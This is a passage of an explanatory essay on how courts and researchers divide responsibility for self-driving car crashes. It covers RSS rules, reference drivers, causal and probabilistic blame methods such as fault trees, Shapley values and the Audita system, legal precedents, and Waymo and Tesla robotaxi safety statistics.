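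The value chosen for minimum braking can decide whether the driver or the pedestrian 40 meters ahead is responsible for a collision. On a road where cars have priority, RSS requires a driver to brake for a pedestrian who steps out at a safe distance. If she steps out closer than that and the car can't stop, the driver isn't responsible. With minimum braking of 4 meters per second squared and the other values unchanged, a car traveling at 17 meters per second needs 49 meters to stop, so she stepped out too close. With minimum braking of 7, it needs 32 meters, so the driver should have stopped. The duty to avoid a crash where possible might still require the driver to brake harder than the minimum, which makes the answer less clear.

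Hidden road users are another difficulty. A driver who assumed that a speeding car or a running child might be behind every obstacle could hardly move. RSS therefore lets drivers assume that people they can't see will behave within reasonable limits, and its designers say a car may assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle won't jump out. On that assumption, Waymo wouldn't be responsible for the collision in Santa Monica. But a careful person outside a school at 8:30 in the morning expects children to run out. The limits can vary with the place, so regulators could require cars to allow for running children near schools. They would then have to decide what running speed cars should assume and how far from the school the rule applies.

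RSS can also leave a crash with nobody clearly responsible. Suppose a driver follows another car at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle it had hidden from view, and the following driver hits that vehicle. He was entitled to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and the RSS paper leaves open whether he is to blame. A court would find this easier, because a careless driver can be liable for a crash without touching either vehicle. RSS also considers only road users, so it can't be used to assess a claim that blames a badly placed street lamp or a manufacturer's advertising.

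Real cars also can't apply the formula exactly. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restated the basic rules precisely enough for a computer to check and found several inconsistencies. The original rules assume that every car always has exact measurements of the other cars' speeds, but real sensors have errors and delays. If the rear car's sensors show the front car doing 20 meters per second when it is really doing 18, the safe distance is about 45 meters instead of the calculated 40, so a driver or software keeping 40 meters back would be too close.

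### Swapping in different drivers

Xiao and colleagues measured how often the choice of reference driver changes whether a crash counts as avoidable. They wanted to test driving software with simulated crashes, but a simulated crash is useful only if a good driver would have avoided it. If another car swerves into the self-driving car's path from a meter away, testers learn nothing about the software from the collision.

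Their system starts from recorded traffic, mainly city scenes from Boston and Singapore. It picks a nearby car that could plausibly cause a conflict and trains it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to cause a collision while still moving realistically. The researchers then replay each collision with that car's movements unchanged and a reference driver controlling the brakes of the car under test. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the driving software.

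The test used 408 collisions and three reference drivers: the fuzzy safety model, a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver, and a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

| Reference driver | Collisions it avoided |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

In the remaining 24% of collisions, about 98, the result depended on which model the researchers used. In these cases, a company and a claimant could each cite a respectable reference driver that supported their side.

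Of the 362 collisions that the fuzzy model avoided, the researchers classed 129 as easy to avoid, 207 as medium and 26 as hard. A claimant would have a much stronger case over an easy one, where comfortable braking was enough, than over a hard one, which needed nearly full braking.

Agreement was worse on other kinds of road. With recordings from Chinese highways, the fuzzy model avoided 76.4% of the collisions, and with recordings from German roundabouts it avoided 57.5%. The reference drivers can only brake, while a real driver at a roundabout might steer away. A competent person might therefore have avoided some collisions that the reference drivers did not.

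The researchers designed their system to produce collisions that a careful driver would avoid, so a high percentage shows that it worked, and we can't infer that driving software is to blame for nearly nine in ten real crashes. When they tested an older method, the fuzzy model could avoid only 7.3% of the collisions it produced. All the road users were vehicles, so the results don't extend to pedestrians. The reference driver also keeps the software's original speed until it has a reason to brake, so the test would miss the main objection to Waymo's driving in Santa Monica.

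### Cars that weigh responsibility themselves

Some researchers would factor responsibility into the car's decisions before a crash. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that compares many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to everyone nearby. It favors paths that keep the total risk low, spread it evenly and limit the worst harm anyone might suffer. It also gives less weight to the risk faced by people who are responsible for the danger.

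Suppose one path carries a risk of 0.020 for a pedestrian who has run out against a red light, and another carries a risk of 0.015 for a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. A car that only minimised total risk would take the path that endangers the cyclist. If the car discounts the pedestrian's risk by half because she broke the rules, her 0.020 counts as 0.010, and the car takes the path that endangers her. The discount can never reach 100%, so the car never ignores her safety completely. Drivers of motor vehicles also always bear some responsibility, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

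The designers think the responsibility discount would be fairer and might discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. They left it out of their simulations because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car, so they haven't shown that it would work. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, the software without the discount shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car.

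Kauppinen makes the philosophical case for the discount in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* He imagines three drunk students who race each other home and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop and can only hit them or swerve onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Swerving would endanger one person instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong because the students chose to take a risk and it would be unfair to make a bystander bear it.

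In a second case, three marathon runners jump in front of a car because misleading signs have sent them off the closed course. They have caused the danger just as the students did, but they had no way of knowing it. Kauppinen thinks the driver should then minimise the harm, even if that means endangering one bystander. On his view, a person becomes liable to bear more of the risk only if she:

- could have known that her action might create a dangerous situation
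- had a reasonable alternative
- acted voluntarily

Being liable in this sense means that she has a weaker claim to protection from the danger than an innocent person has, not that she deserves to be hurt.

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the car's user. If a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or plunge into a ravine with its user, he thinks it should usually favour the sunbather. The user chose to travel by car, knowing that cars can endanger people. His liability is low because he took good care of the car, and Kauppinen suggests that the software might even choose at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering the user. Kauppinen replies to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that their argument about bad luck may show that the user isn't blameworthy, but not that a stranger should bear the risk of his journey.

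This is a reasonable argument about what would be fair if we knew the facts, but a car seldom has that information. It might detect that a pedestrian is crossing against a red light, but not that she is running from an attacker. Geisslinger and his colleagues accept this limit and would go ahead with imperfect information. Kauppinen is more doubtful. He thinks people are much better than cars at telling recklessness from bad luck, and suggests that human drivers might have to take over where there are many pedestrians, even though this would probably cause more crashes overall.

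The girl in Santa Monica crossed in the middle of a block. If software treated that as breaking the rules, it would give her safety less weight, although a nine-year-old hurrying to school may not have understood the danger. A court can consider her age and what she could see before deciding how much responsibility she bears. The car's software would have to estimate her responsibility in a fraction of a second, and she could be badly hurt if the estimate were wrong.

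## Using probabilities to divide responsibility among several causes

A reference driver can help a court decide whether one party was careless, but many crashes involve more than one careless party. Suppose the car on the dark road has a software fault that makes it miss pedestrians in dark clothes, and its supervisor is reading messages when it hits the pedestrian. Either working software or an attentive supervisor would have braked for her.

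The software fault and the inattention are both but-for causes, because fixing either one would have saved the victim. The but-for test doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, so it doesn't help a jury decide whether the manufacturer should bear 20% of the fault or 80%.

The but-for test does even worse when either of two failures would have been enough by itself. Suppose a car's brakes have failed and its software has also missed a red light. Fixing only the brakes or only the software wouldn't have stopped the car, so neither failure is a but-for cause. Courts avoid this absurd result with other tests. California's juries look for a "substantial factor", and the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The brake failure passes Wright's test because it, the car's speed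 and the pedestrian's position were together sufficient for the harm, and the other two wouldn't have been sufficient without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with a mathematical definition of causation that handles such cases similarly, but both still give a yes or no answer.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s to work out which combinations of small failures add up to a big one. American aviation and nuclear regulators require them, according to Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*. The top of the tree is the accident, and the branches lead down to basic events such as a broken part. At an OR gate, one of the events below is enough. At an AND gate, all of them must happen. Here is a small tree for the night-time crash:

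- The car hits the pedestrian (OR)
  - The brakes fail
  - Nobody brakes (AND)
    - The software misses her
    - The supervisor looks away

A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to produce the accident and includes no unnecessary events. This tree has two: brake failure alone, and the software's mistake together with the supervisor's inattention. If the software misses 1% of pedestrians who step out and the supervisor looks away 30% of the time, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or three in every thousand encounters. Brake failure adds very little if it happens once in 100,000 encounters.

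That multiplication is correct only if the two events are independent, and darkness could make both more likely. Suppose half of the encounters happen in the dark, when the software misses 1.8% of pedestrians and a tired supervisor looks away half the time. In daylight the figures are 0.2% and 10%. The averages are still 1% and 30%, but the failures coincide in 4.6 encounters per thousand instead of three.

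An investigator can include the darkness by using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain and has a table of probabilities, and each arrow shows a direct dependence. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised these networks in 1985 (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019, *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)*). In the example, arrows would run from darkness to the software's mistake and to the supervisor's inattention, and from those to the crash. The investigator can also reason backwards. If she knows only that both failures happened, the probability that it was dark rises from 50% to about 98%, which might lead her to ask about the street lamps.

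BMW relied on this kind of analysis when it developed its Level 3 system. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more miss the same person is about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

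Assuming independence therefore replaces 99,000 test encounters. If fog blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in a first analysis, but an expert witness might rely on that analysis alone.

### Dividing blame among components

Swaminathan Gopalswamy and Sivakumar Rathinam, engineers at Texas A&M University, have used a Bayesian network to divide blame. In *Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy* (2018), they proposed moving much of a car's sensing to roadside equipment. The carmaker would be responsible for the steering, power and brakes; a road operator for the sensors; and a third company for the software that decides what the car does. The carmaker would then face roughly the liability it has today.

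To estimate each company's share, they assume that components fail independently and that all components at fault in a crash are equally to blame. In their invented example, the chance of a fault is 5% for the car's controls, 10% for the roadside sensors and 30% for the decision software. They consider a crash in which exactly two of the three failed, without knowing which two.

| Components at fault | Probability |
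|---|---|
| Controls and roadside sensors | 7.7% |
| Controls and decision software | 29.7% |
| Roadside sensors and decision software | 62.6% |

Each component gets half the blame in the cases where it failed. The roadside sensors' share is therefore half of 7.7% plus half of 62.6%, or about 35%. The controls get about 19% and the decision software about 46%.

The independence assumption is doubtful here too, because decision software will probably make bad decisions when it gets bad information from the roadside. Suppose the software fails 90% of the time when the sensors fail, but still 30% of the time overall. The controls' share then drops from 19% to about 6%, even though the controls are no more reliable than before. The sensors' share rises to 45% and the software's to 50%.

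The shares are also averages over crashes that nobody has investigated yet. If the logs show that the sensors and the decision software failed, the equal-blame rule gives each 50% and the controls nothing. The calculation might help the companies agree in advance on how to share the cost of insurance, but it is little help with a crash that has good data. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues point out that Gopalswamy and Rathinam evaluated only a hypothetical case, and the two engineers say it is an open question whether companies could split liability this way in practice.

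### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a computer science paper from 2004, measure how close something came to being a but-for cause. The degree of responsibility is:

1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

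In the night-time crash, the software fault and the inattention each have a degree of 1, because fixing either would have prevented the crash. In the red-light crash, the failed brakes and the software's mistake each have a degree of 1/2, because preventing the crash would have required fixing both. A cause's degree is lower when more of the other causes must be fixed before it makes a difference. The degrees add up to 2 in the first crash and 1 in the second, so they aren't shares of responsibility, and a jury can't use them alone to divide $10 million.

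Two experts who agree on what happened could also report different degrees of responsibility if their models allow different possibilities. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Billy's throw isn't a cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows Billy's rock to miss even when Suzy doesn't throw, but 1/2 if it assumes that he never misses.

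Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should have expected, given what she knew before she acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Blame in this sense is closer to negligence. Suppose a manager releases driving software that she thinks has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that will cause a crash. If the flaw would make the release a but-for cause of the crash, her degree of blame is 0.05. If an engineer's unread report on her desk put the chance at 40%, a lawyer would argue that she should have known this and that her degree of blame is 0.40. Chockler and Halpern draw the same distinction between what someone believed and what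 they should have known, using the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger.

However, their definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had. The manager would have the same degree of blame for a crash whether the release was expected to prevent fifty other crashes or none.

### How much a human supervisor contributes

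The person a company puts in the driver's seat may have very little influence over what the car does. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University tried to measure that influence. Their 2019 paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describes the measure as the average share of the "unique human contribution" to outcomes.

The measure comes from information theory, in which entropy is a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a 10% chance has about 0.47 bits. The human's share is:

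uncertainty about the outcome once we know what the automation did ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

Suppose a car's software decides to brake in half of all encounters, and its supervisor overrides one decision in ten, whether or not the decision was to brake. The car then brakes half the time, so the total uncertainty about whether it brakes is 1 bit. Once we know the software's decision, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the supervisor's share of responsibility is 47%. If the supervisor never intervenes, we can predict the outcome with certainty from the software's decision, and the supervisor's share is zero.

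That result is awkward for assigning fault. A supervisor who watches television and never touches the brakes would score zero, even though prosecutors would charge him for failing to brake. A supervisor who overrode one decision in ten at random would score the same 47% as one who overrode only the mistakes.

The measure is more useful for judging the job than the person doing it. If the car's warnings come too late for even an attentive supervisor to act, his share will be near zero, and the company has given him responsibility without control. Elish called this problem a moral crumple zone. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, meant the measure for system designers and regulators. Their model assumes constant conditions and exact knowledge of how the human and the automation perform. It also ignores timing, which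 decides many crashes. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration, describes itself as an initial step and leaves more complex automation to future work.

### An example with four probabilities

To divide responsibility for the night-time crash, we need to know how likely it would have been with each failure, with both and with neither. These numbers are invented:

| | Supervisor watching | Supervisor inattentive |
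|---|---|---|
| Software working | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Software faulty | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Imagine 1,000 nights like this one with both failures, producing 600 crashes. If the software had worked on all those nights, there would have been only 20 crashes. So if the car has crashed with both failures present, the probability that the software fault was necessary is:

(0.60 − 0.02) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 97%

If the supervisor had been watching instead, there would have been 100 crashes. The probability that his inattention was necessary is:

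(0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 83%

Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity. The calculation assumes that the four probabilities fit the conditions of that night and measure the effects of the failures themselves. They would be misleading if, for example, supervisors mostly looked away on easy roads where crashes are rare anyway. The calculation also assumes that fixing a failure never causes a crash that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Without this assumption, 97% and 83% are minimums.

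Both figures are well above 50%, so a civil jury that accepted them could find that each failure was more likely than not a but-for cause. But the figures add up to 180%, because both failures were necessary in at least 481 of the 600 crashes. A jury would still need some way to divide responsibility when both failures were necessary.

One method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the gains when several people cooperate. Applied to a crash, the method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the risk.

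| Order | Added by software fault | Added by inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault first | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| Inattention first | 0.580 | 0.019 |
| Average | 0.3395 | 0.2595 |

Together, the two failures raise the risk from 0.001 to 0.60, an increase of 0.599. The software fault's average is about 57% of that increase, and the average for inattention is about 43%.

These results are sensitive to the starting numbers. Suppose new tests show that an attentive supervisor would have failed to prevent the crash 30% of the time, not 10%, because the pedestrian was hard to see. The probability that his inattention was necessary falls to exactly 50%, which is just short of "more probably true than not", so the claim against him might fail completely. Or suppose the crash probability with inattention alone is 0.20 instead of 0.02, because even working software often misses people on this road.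 The larger share then moves from the software fault to the supervisor.

| Inputs | Software fault necessary | Inattention necessary | Shapley division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 83% | 57 to 43 |
| Software fault alone: 0.30 | 97% | 50% | 73 to 27 |
| Inattention alone: 0.20 | 67% | 83% | 42 to 58 |

A reference driver could supply one of these inputs, the crash risk with the software fault alone, because that risk is the chance that an attentive supervisor fails to prevent the crash. But this figure is uncertain, because small changes to the assumed speed or braking can change it a lot.

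### Several ways to divide the same risk

Even if both sides accept the original four probabilities, they can defend very different divisions.

| Method | Software fault | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| In proportion to the probabilities of necessity | 54% | 46% |
| Shapley values | 57% | 43% |
| In proportion to the risk each adds alone | 84% | 16% |
| Software fault first | 17% | 83% |
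| Inattention first | 97% | 3% |

If the pedestrian's losses are $10 million, the manufacturer's share could be anything from $1.7 million to $9.7 million.

The last two rows reflect a real disagreement about responsibility. A manufacturer could say that the supervisor knew the software might fail, so we should take the fault as given and ask how much his inattention added. The supervisor could reply that people predictably stop watching reliable machines, so the manufacturer should have taken his inattention as given. Shapley's method averages the two positions. It is the only method that meets a set of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable causes get equal shares, and a cause that never adds anything gets nothing. These conditions are attractive, but a court has no particular reason to consider the manufacturer's and supervisor's arguments equally good.

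The division also depends on how an expert counts the causes. Suppose a crash wouldn't have happened without a software fault, a weak driver-monitoring system and an inattentive supervisor all being present. Shapley's method gives each cause a third of the responsibility, so the manufacturer bears two thirds. If the manufacturer's expert describes the software and the monitoring as one "driver assistance system", its share falls to half.

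Leaving out a cause can matter just as much. All four probabilities in the example assume that the pedestrian has already stepped out. If we add her crossing as a third cause, without which the risk is zero, it gets the largest share, at 37%. The software fault gets 35% and the inattention 28%. These shares would be the same if she had been on a marked crosswalk with a green signal. Her crossing would still be a cause of the crash, because the car could not have hit her otherwise, but no sensible jury would reduce her compensation for it.

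### Signed logs and the Audita system

Two proposals from 2026 try to combine causation with wrongdoing. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for incidents involving groups of robots and AI programs. Each participant digitally signs every command it sends and includes references to the messages it was acting on. The system stores the commands in a tamper-evident record that anyone can check. After an accident, it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, identifies the causes among the rest, and reruns the events without each cause to confirm that removing it would have prevented the harm. A missing command, such as a stop signal that a supervisor should have sent, can also count as a cause.

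Audita grades each cause with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. It reports separately whether each participant had a duty and broke it, so it can identify someone who was careless but made no difference to the crash. If evidence is missing, it gives a range instead of a single degree. If a company lost a crash file, the gap would be visible in the record, whereas in *Benavides* there was confusion over the Autopilot data.

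Du and Chen prove that forged messages can't change the verdict, and that deleting evidence can't raise the minimum degree of a participant whose own messages are all intact. They also prove that someone who followed every registered duty can't be found culpable, although a malicious insider can still make that person a genuine cause of the harm. The proofs assume that nobody steals a signing key, that the participants influence one another only through recorded messages, and that investigators can rerun the software exactly.

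Those assumptions suit a warehouse better than a road. A supervisor looking at his phone leaves no signed message, and nobody can rerun a pedestrian's decision to cross. Investigators could still use the log to establish what the software did and which company's program sent each command.

Du and Chen tested the system on simulated robot accidents patterned on 42 public accident records, and on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. On the main robot tests, it recovered the correct degrees of responsibility exactly. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it assigned no blame, while language models judging the same accidents assigned blame every time. On the mathematics problems, its average error was about 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language-model judge and 0.22 for Shapley values.

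These results show that the system computes what its designers intended, but they are weaker evidence that it divides responsibility correctly. The answers counted as correct were based on Chockler and Halpern's degrees and the designers' rules about duty, so Shapley values scored lower partly because they measure something different. Shapley values did better than Audita with the smallest language model. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the findings on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases while the causal results stayed the same. Someone still has to choose that standard, as a legislature or jury does now. Du and Chen intend the output as evidence for a court, not as a division of liability.

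### A map of fault for courts

*Operational Agency*, the legal paper that discusses the Cruise crash, proposes a diagram instead of a calculation, with circles for people, companies and AI systems and arrows showing who influenced whom. A court would mark each arrow heavy, moderate or light after considering the AI system's goal, the harm it could predict and its safeguards. An AI system can't be liable, so the court would follow the arrows back to the people and companies behind it. One email warning of a danger might justify a moderate weight, while a pattern of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons might justify a heavy one.

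In the Cruise case, the paper focuses on the link from the company to its driving system. It argues that the software was badly designed because it tried to pull over after hitting someone, whereas Waymo and Mobileye had published plans for their cars to stop safely after a collision or failure. This is a good argument about the dragging that followed the collision. The paper also cites Cruise's post-crash recall and investigation as evidence that the company should have foreseen the danger, but these mainly show what Cruise learned afterwards.

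The diagram could help jurors organise evidence about a company's choices, which the four-probability example leaves out. However, the paper leaves factual causation and damages to other parts of the law. It illustrates the method with cases but doesn't test whether different people would reach the same weights, and it gives no rule for turning "heavy" and "moderate" into 70% and 30%. The Cruise analysis doesn't weigh the company's conduct against the Nissan driver's, though the Nissan hit the pedestrian first.

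### What a jury could do with the numbers

Lawyers have drawn diagrams of evidence since at least 1913, and *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) cites later work that applies Bayesian networks to legal arguments. These methods mostly help people work out what happened, which is easier to check than how much blame each party deserves.

American courts have good reason to be careful with invented probabilities. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor took a description of a couple who had committed a robbery, including a partly yellow car and a man with a moustache, and multiplied guesses about how common each feature was. He told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was one in 12 million. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction, objecting that he had no evidence for the individual numbers or for treating the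 features as independent. An expert who multiplied the chance of a software fault by the chance of an inattentive supervisor would need to answer both objections.

Courts have sometimes divided damages by risk when they couldn't establish who caused the harm. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), Britain's highest court held that employers who had wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos should each pay according to how much they had added to his risk of mesothelioma, a cancer. Under this rule, workers would have lost the share of damages owed by any employer that had gone out of business. Within months, Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma and made each responsible employer liable for the whole loss. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could similarly lose 57% of the damages if a court assigned that share of responsibility to a bankrupt software company.

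Jurors also consider more than risk. Di and colleagues describe dividing fault between drivers and pedestrians in Arizona and many other states as a "complex calculus". Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American law, jurors should consider both the strength of the causal connection and the nature of each party's conduct, including whether it knew about the danger. A supervisor would have the same Shapley share, 43%, whether they looked away because a child was choking in the back seat or because they were watching television. A manufacturer's share would be 57% whether it had never seen the software fault before or had postponed the repair to meet a launch date.

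Jurors don't have to explain their percentages, so we can't tell how much of Tesla's 33% in *Benavides* reflected the effect of Autopilot's design and how much reflected the company's failure to act on the NTSB's recommendation. A risk model could help jurors with the causal part of such a decision. An expert could use one to tell them that the supervisor's inattention was probably necessary for the crash, and to show how weaker brakes or a darker road would change that conclusion. The jurors would still decide how badly the supervisor and the manufacturer had behaved.

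## What a fleet's safety record says about one crash

A company sued over one crash will probably want the jury to hear about the millions of miles its cars have driven without one. Waymo has the largest such record. In March 2026, it published results for 170.7 million driverless miles driven through the end of 2025. Its latest update covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

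Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The last column allows for chance, because a fleet with the same underlying risk could have had somewhat more or fewer crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range for Waymo |
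|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 157 to 212 |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 63 to 100 |

Even the top of each range is far below the benchmark, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The number of serious crashes stayed at three between the two updates, although the total mileage grew by about 100 million miles. That is encouraging, but Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown", so the count may rise. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

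### How much depends on the benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies Waymo's method to the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares them with human figures for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo also raises the human injury figures, because the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

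Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They left the police-reported crash figures for human drivers unchanged and read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes.

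From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more significant crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 32% of the human rate, with a 95% range of 25% to 40%.

The benchmarks are far apart. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the insurance researchers Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area, and Waymo concentrates on the busier parts of it. Both methods still show a large improvement, with 90% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's figures and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues'.

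In about half of the 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo car was empty. That lowers the injury count even if the driving is no better. It doesn't affect the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The record is also less certain for a single kind of crash. In the insurance researchers' sample, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, but the range runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. The longer record is more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes against a benchmark of 65. The absence of deaths in the 50 million miles is also weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance.

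### Whose fault the crashes were

Waymo's headline figures include crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues tried to judge who was mainly responsible in 64 crashes involving Waymos. They thought the Waymo was the main contributor in five and might have been in another five. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. These judgments depend on accounts that the companies wrote, which often lack detail.

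Insurance claims indicate fault better than crash counts do, because liability insurance pays for harm the insured person or company is legally responsible for. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo to study Waymo's claims. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. Human drivers would have had only about four injury claims over that distance, so it was too early to conclude much from the lack of them.

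A second study covered about 25 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, and its claim rates were 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which have better safety equipment than older cars, and found that Waymo's rates were 86% and 90% lower.

A claim does not establish fault, because insurers sometimes settle weak claims, as GM may have done with the motorcyclist in San Francisco. Some people never file a claim, and others file years later. The studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm than human drivers, but the jury in a particular case still has to decide whether the company should pay.

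### A fleet with few miles

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin has a much shorter record. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, and Electrek (2026) reported a 15th in March. Fifteen crashes in 800,000 miles would be one per 53,000 miles.

To allow for chance, statisticians often use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events to expect when their average rate is steady. If the true average over this distance were 8.4 crashes, Tesla would have had 15 or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were 24.7, Tesla would have had 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These two averages give the limits of the 95% range:

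800,000 ÷ 24.7 ≈ 32,000 miles per crash

800,000 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 95,000 miles per crash

The range assumes the mileage is right, which is doubtful. Electrek extrapolated its figure of 800,000 miles from about 500,000 at the end of November, while Fortune put the November figure at about 700,000.

According to Tesla's own safety reports, the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Tesla's whole range is worse than that, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but a difference in what counts as a crash might explain it. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* lists five of the crashes. In two of them, a Tesla backed into something at 1 or 2 miles an hour, a kind of collision many human drivers would never report. In another, the Tesla was stationary when it and a bus collided. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) says the bus driver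 was almost certainly at fault in that crash, but that outsiders can't tell who was at fault in the rest because Tesla redacts its accounts.

Counting only the crashes where Tesla was at fault would bias the comparison in Tesla's favor, because the human figure of one per 229,000 miles isn't limited to crashes the driver caused. If Tesla was at fault in only six of the 15 crashes, the range for those six would be one per 61,000 to one per 363,000 miles, which includes the human figure. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories, says Tesla was at least partly at fault in six of 17 crashes up to March 2026. Its source is a social media post, and it gives no new mileage for the two extra crashes.

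Fortune and Electrek also compare Tesla's robotaxis with a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look eight times worse. That rate seems to count crashes rather than vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts only once, even though it involves two drivers. Waymo's site cites national police data for 2022, which show 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash per 540,000 miles, but the average vehicle is in a crash every 304,000 miles. Against the per-vehicle rate, Tesla's robotaxis look about five times worse.

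The gap could be smaller still if only 22% of Tesla's 15 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the insurance researchers' sample. Tesla would then have had about one such crash per 247,000 miles, compared with one per 246,000 for human drivers in that study. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of many trivial bumps by the time Tesla's service began. Basenor also says that every Tesla crash happened with a safety monitor in the car, and the monitors may have prevented others. We can't tell from the available data whether Tesla's robotaxis are much worse than human drivers or about as good.

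### Twice as safe as human drivers

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks courts should judge whether driving software was reasonably designed by how the whole fleet performs, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash, because one operating system drives every car in the fleet. In his view, if testing before the cars went on sale showed that they were at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the manufacturer would have met its duty to program them reasonably safely.

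The manufacturer could still be liable for:

- broken hardware, such as a failed sensor
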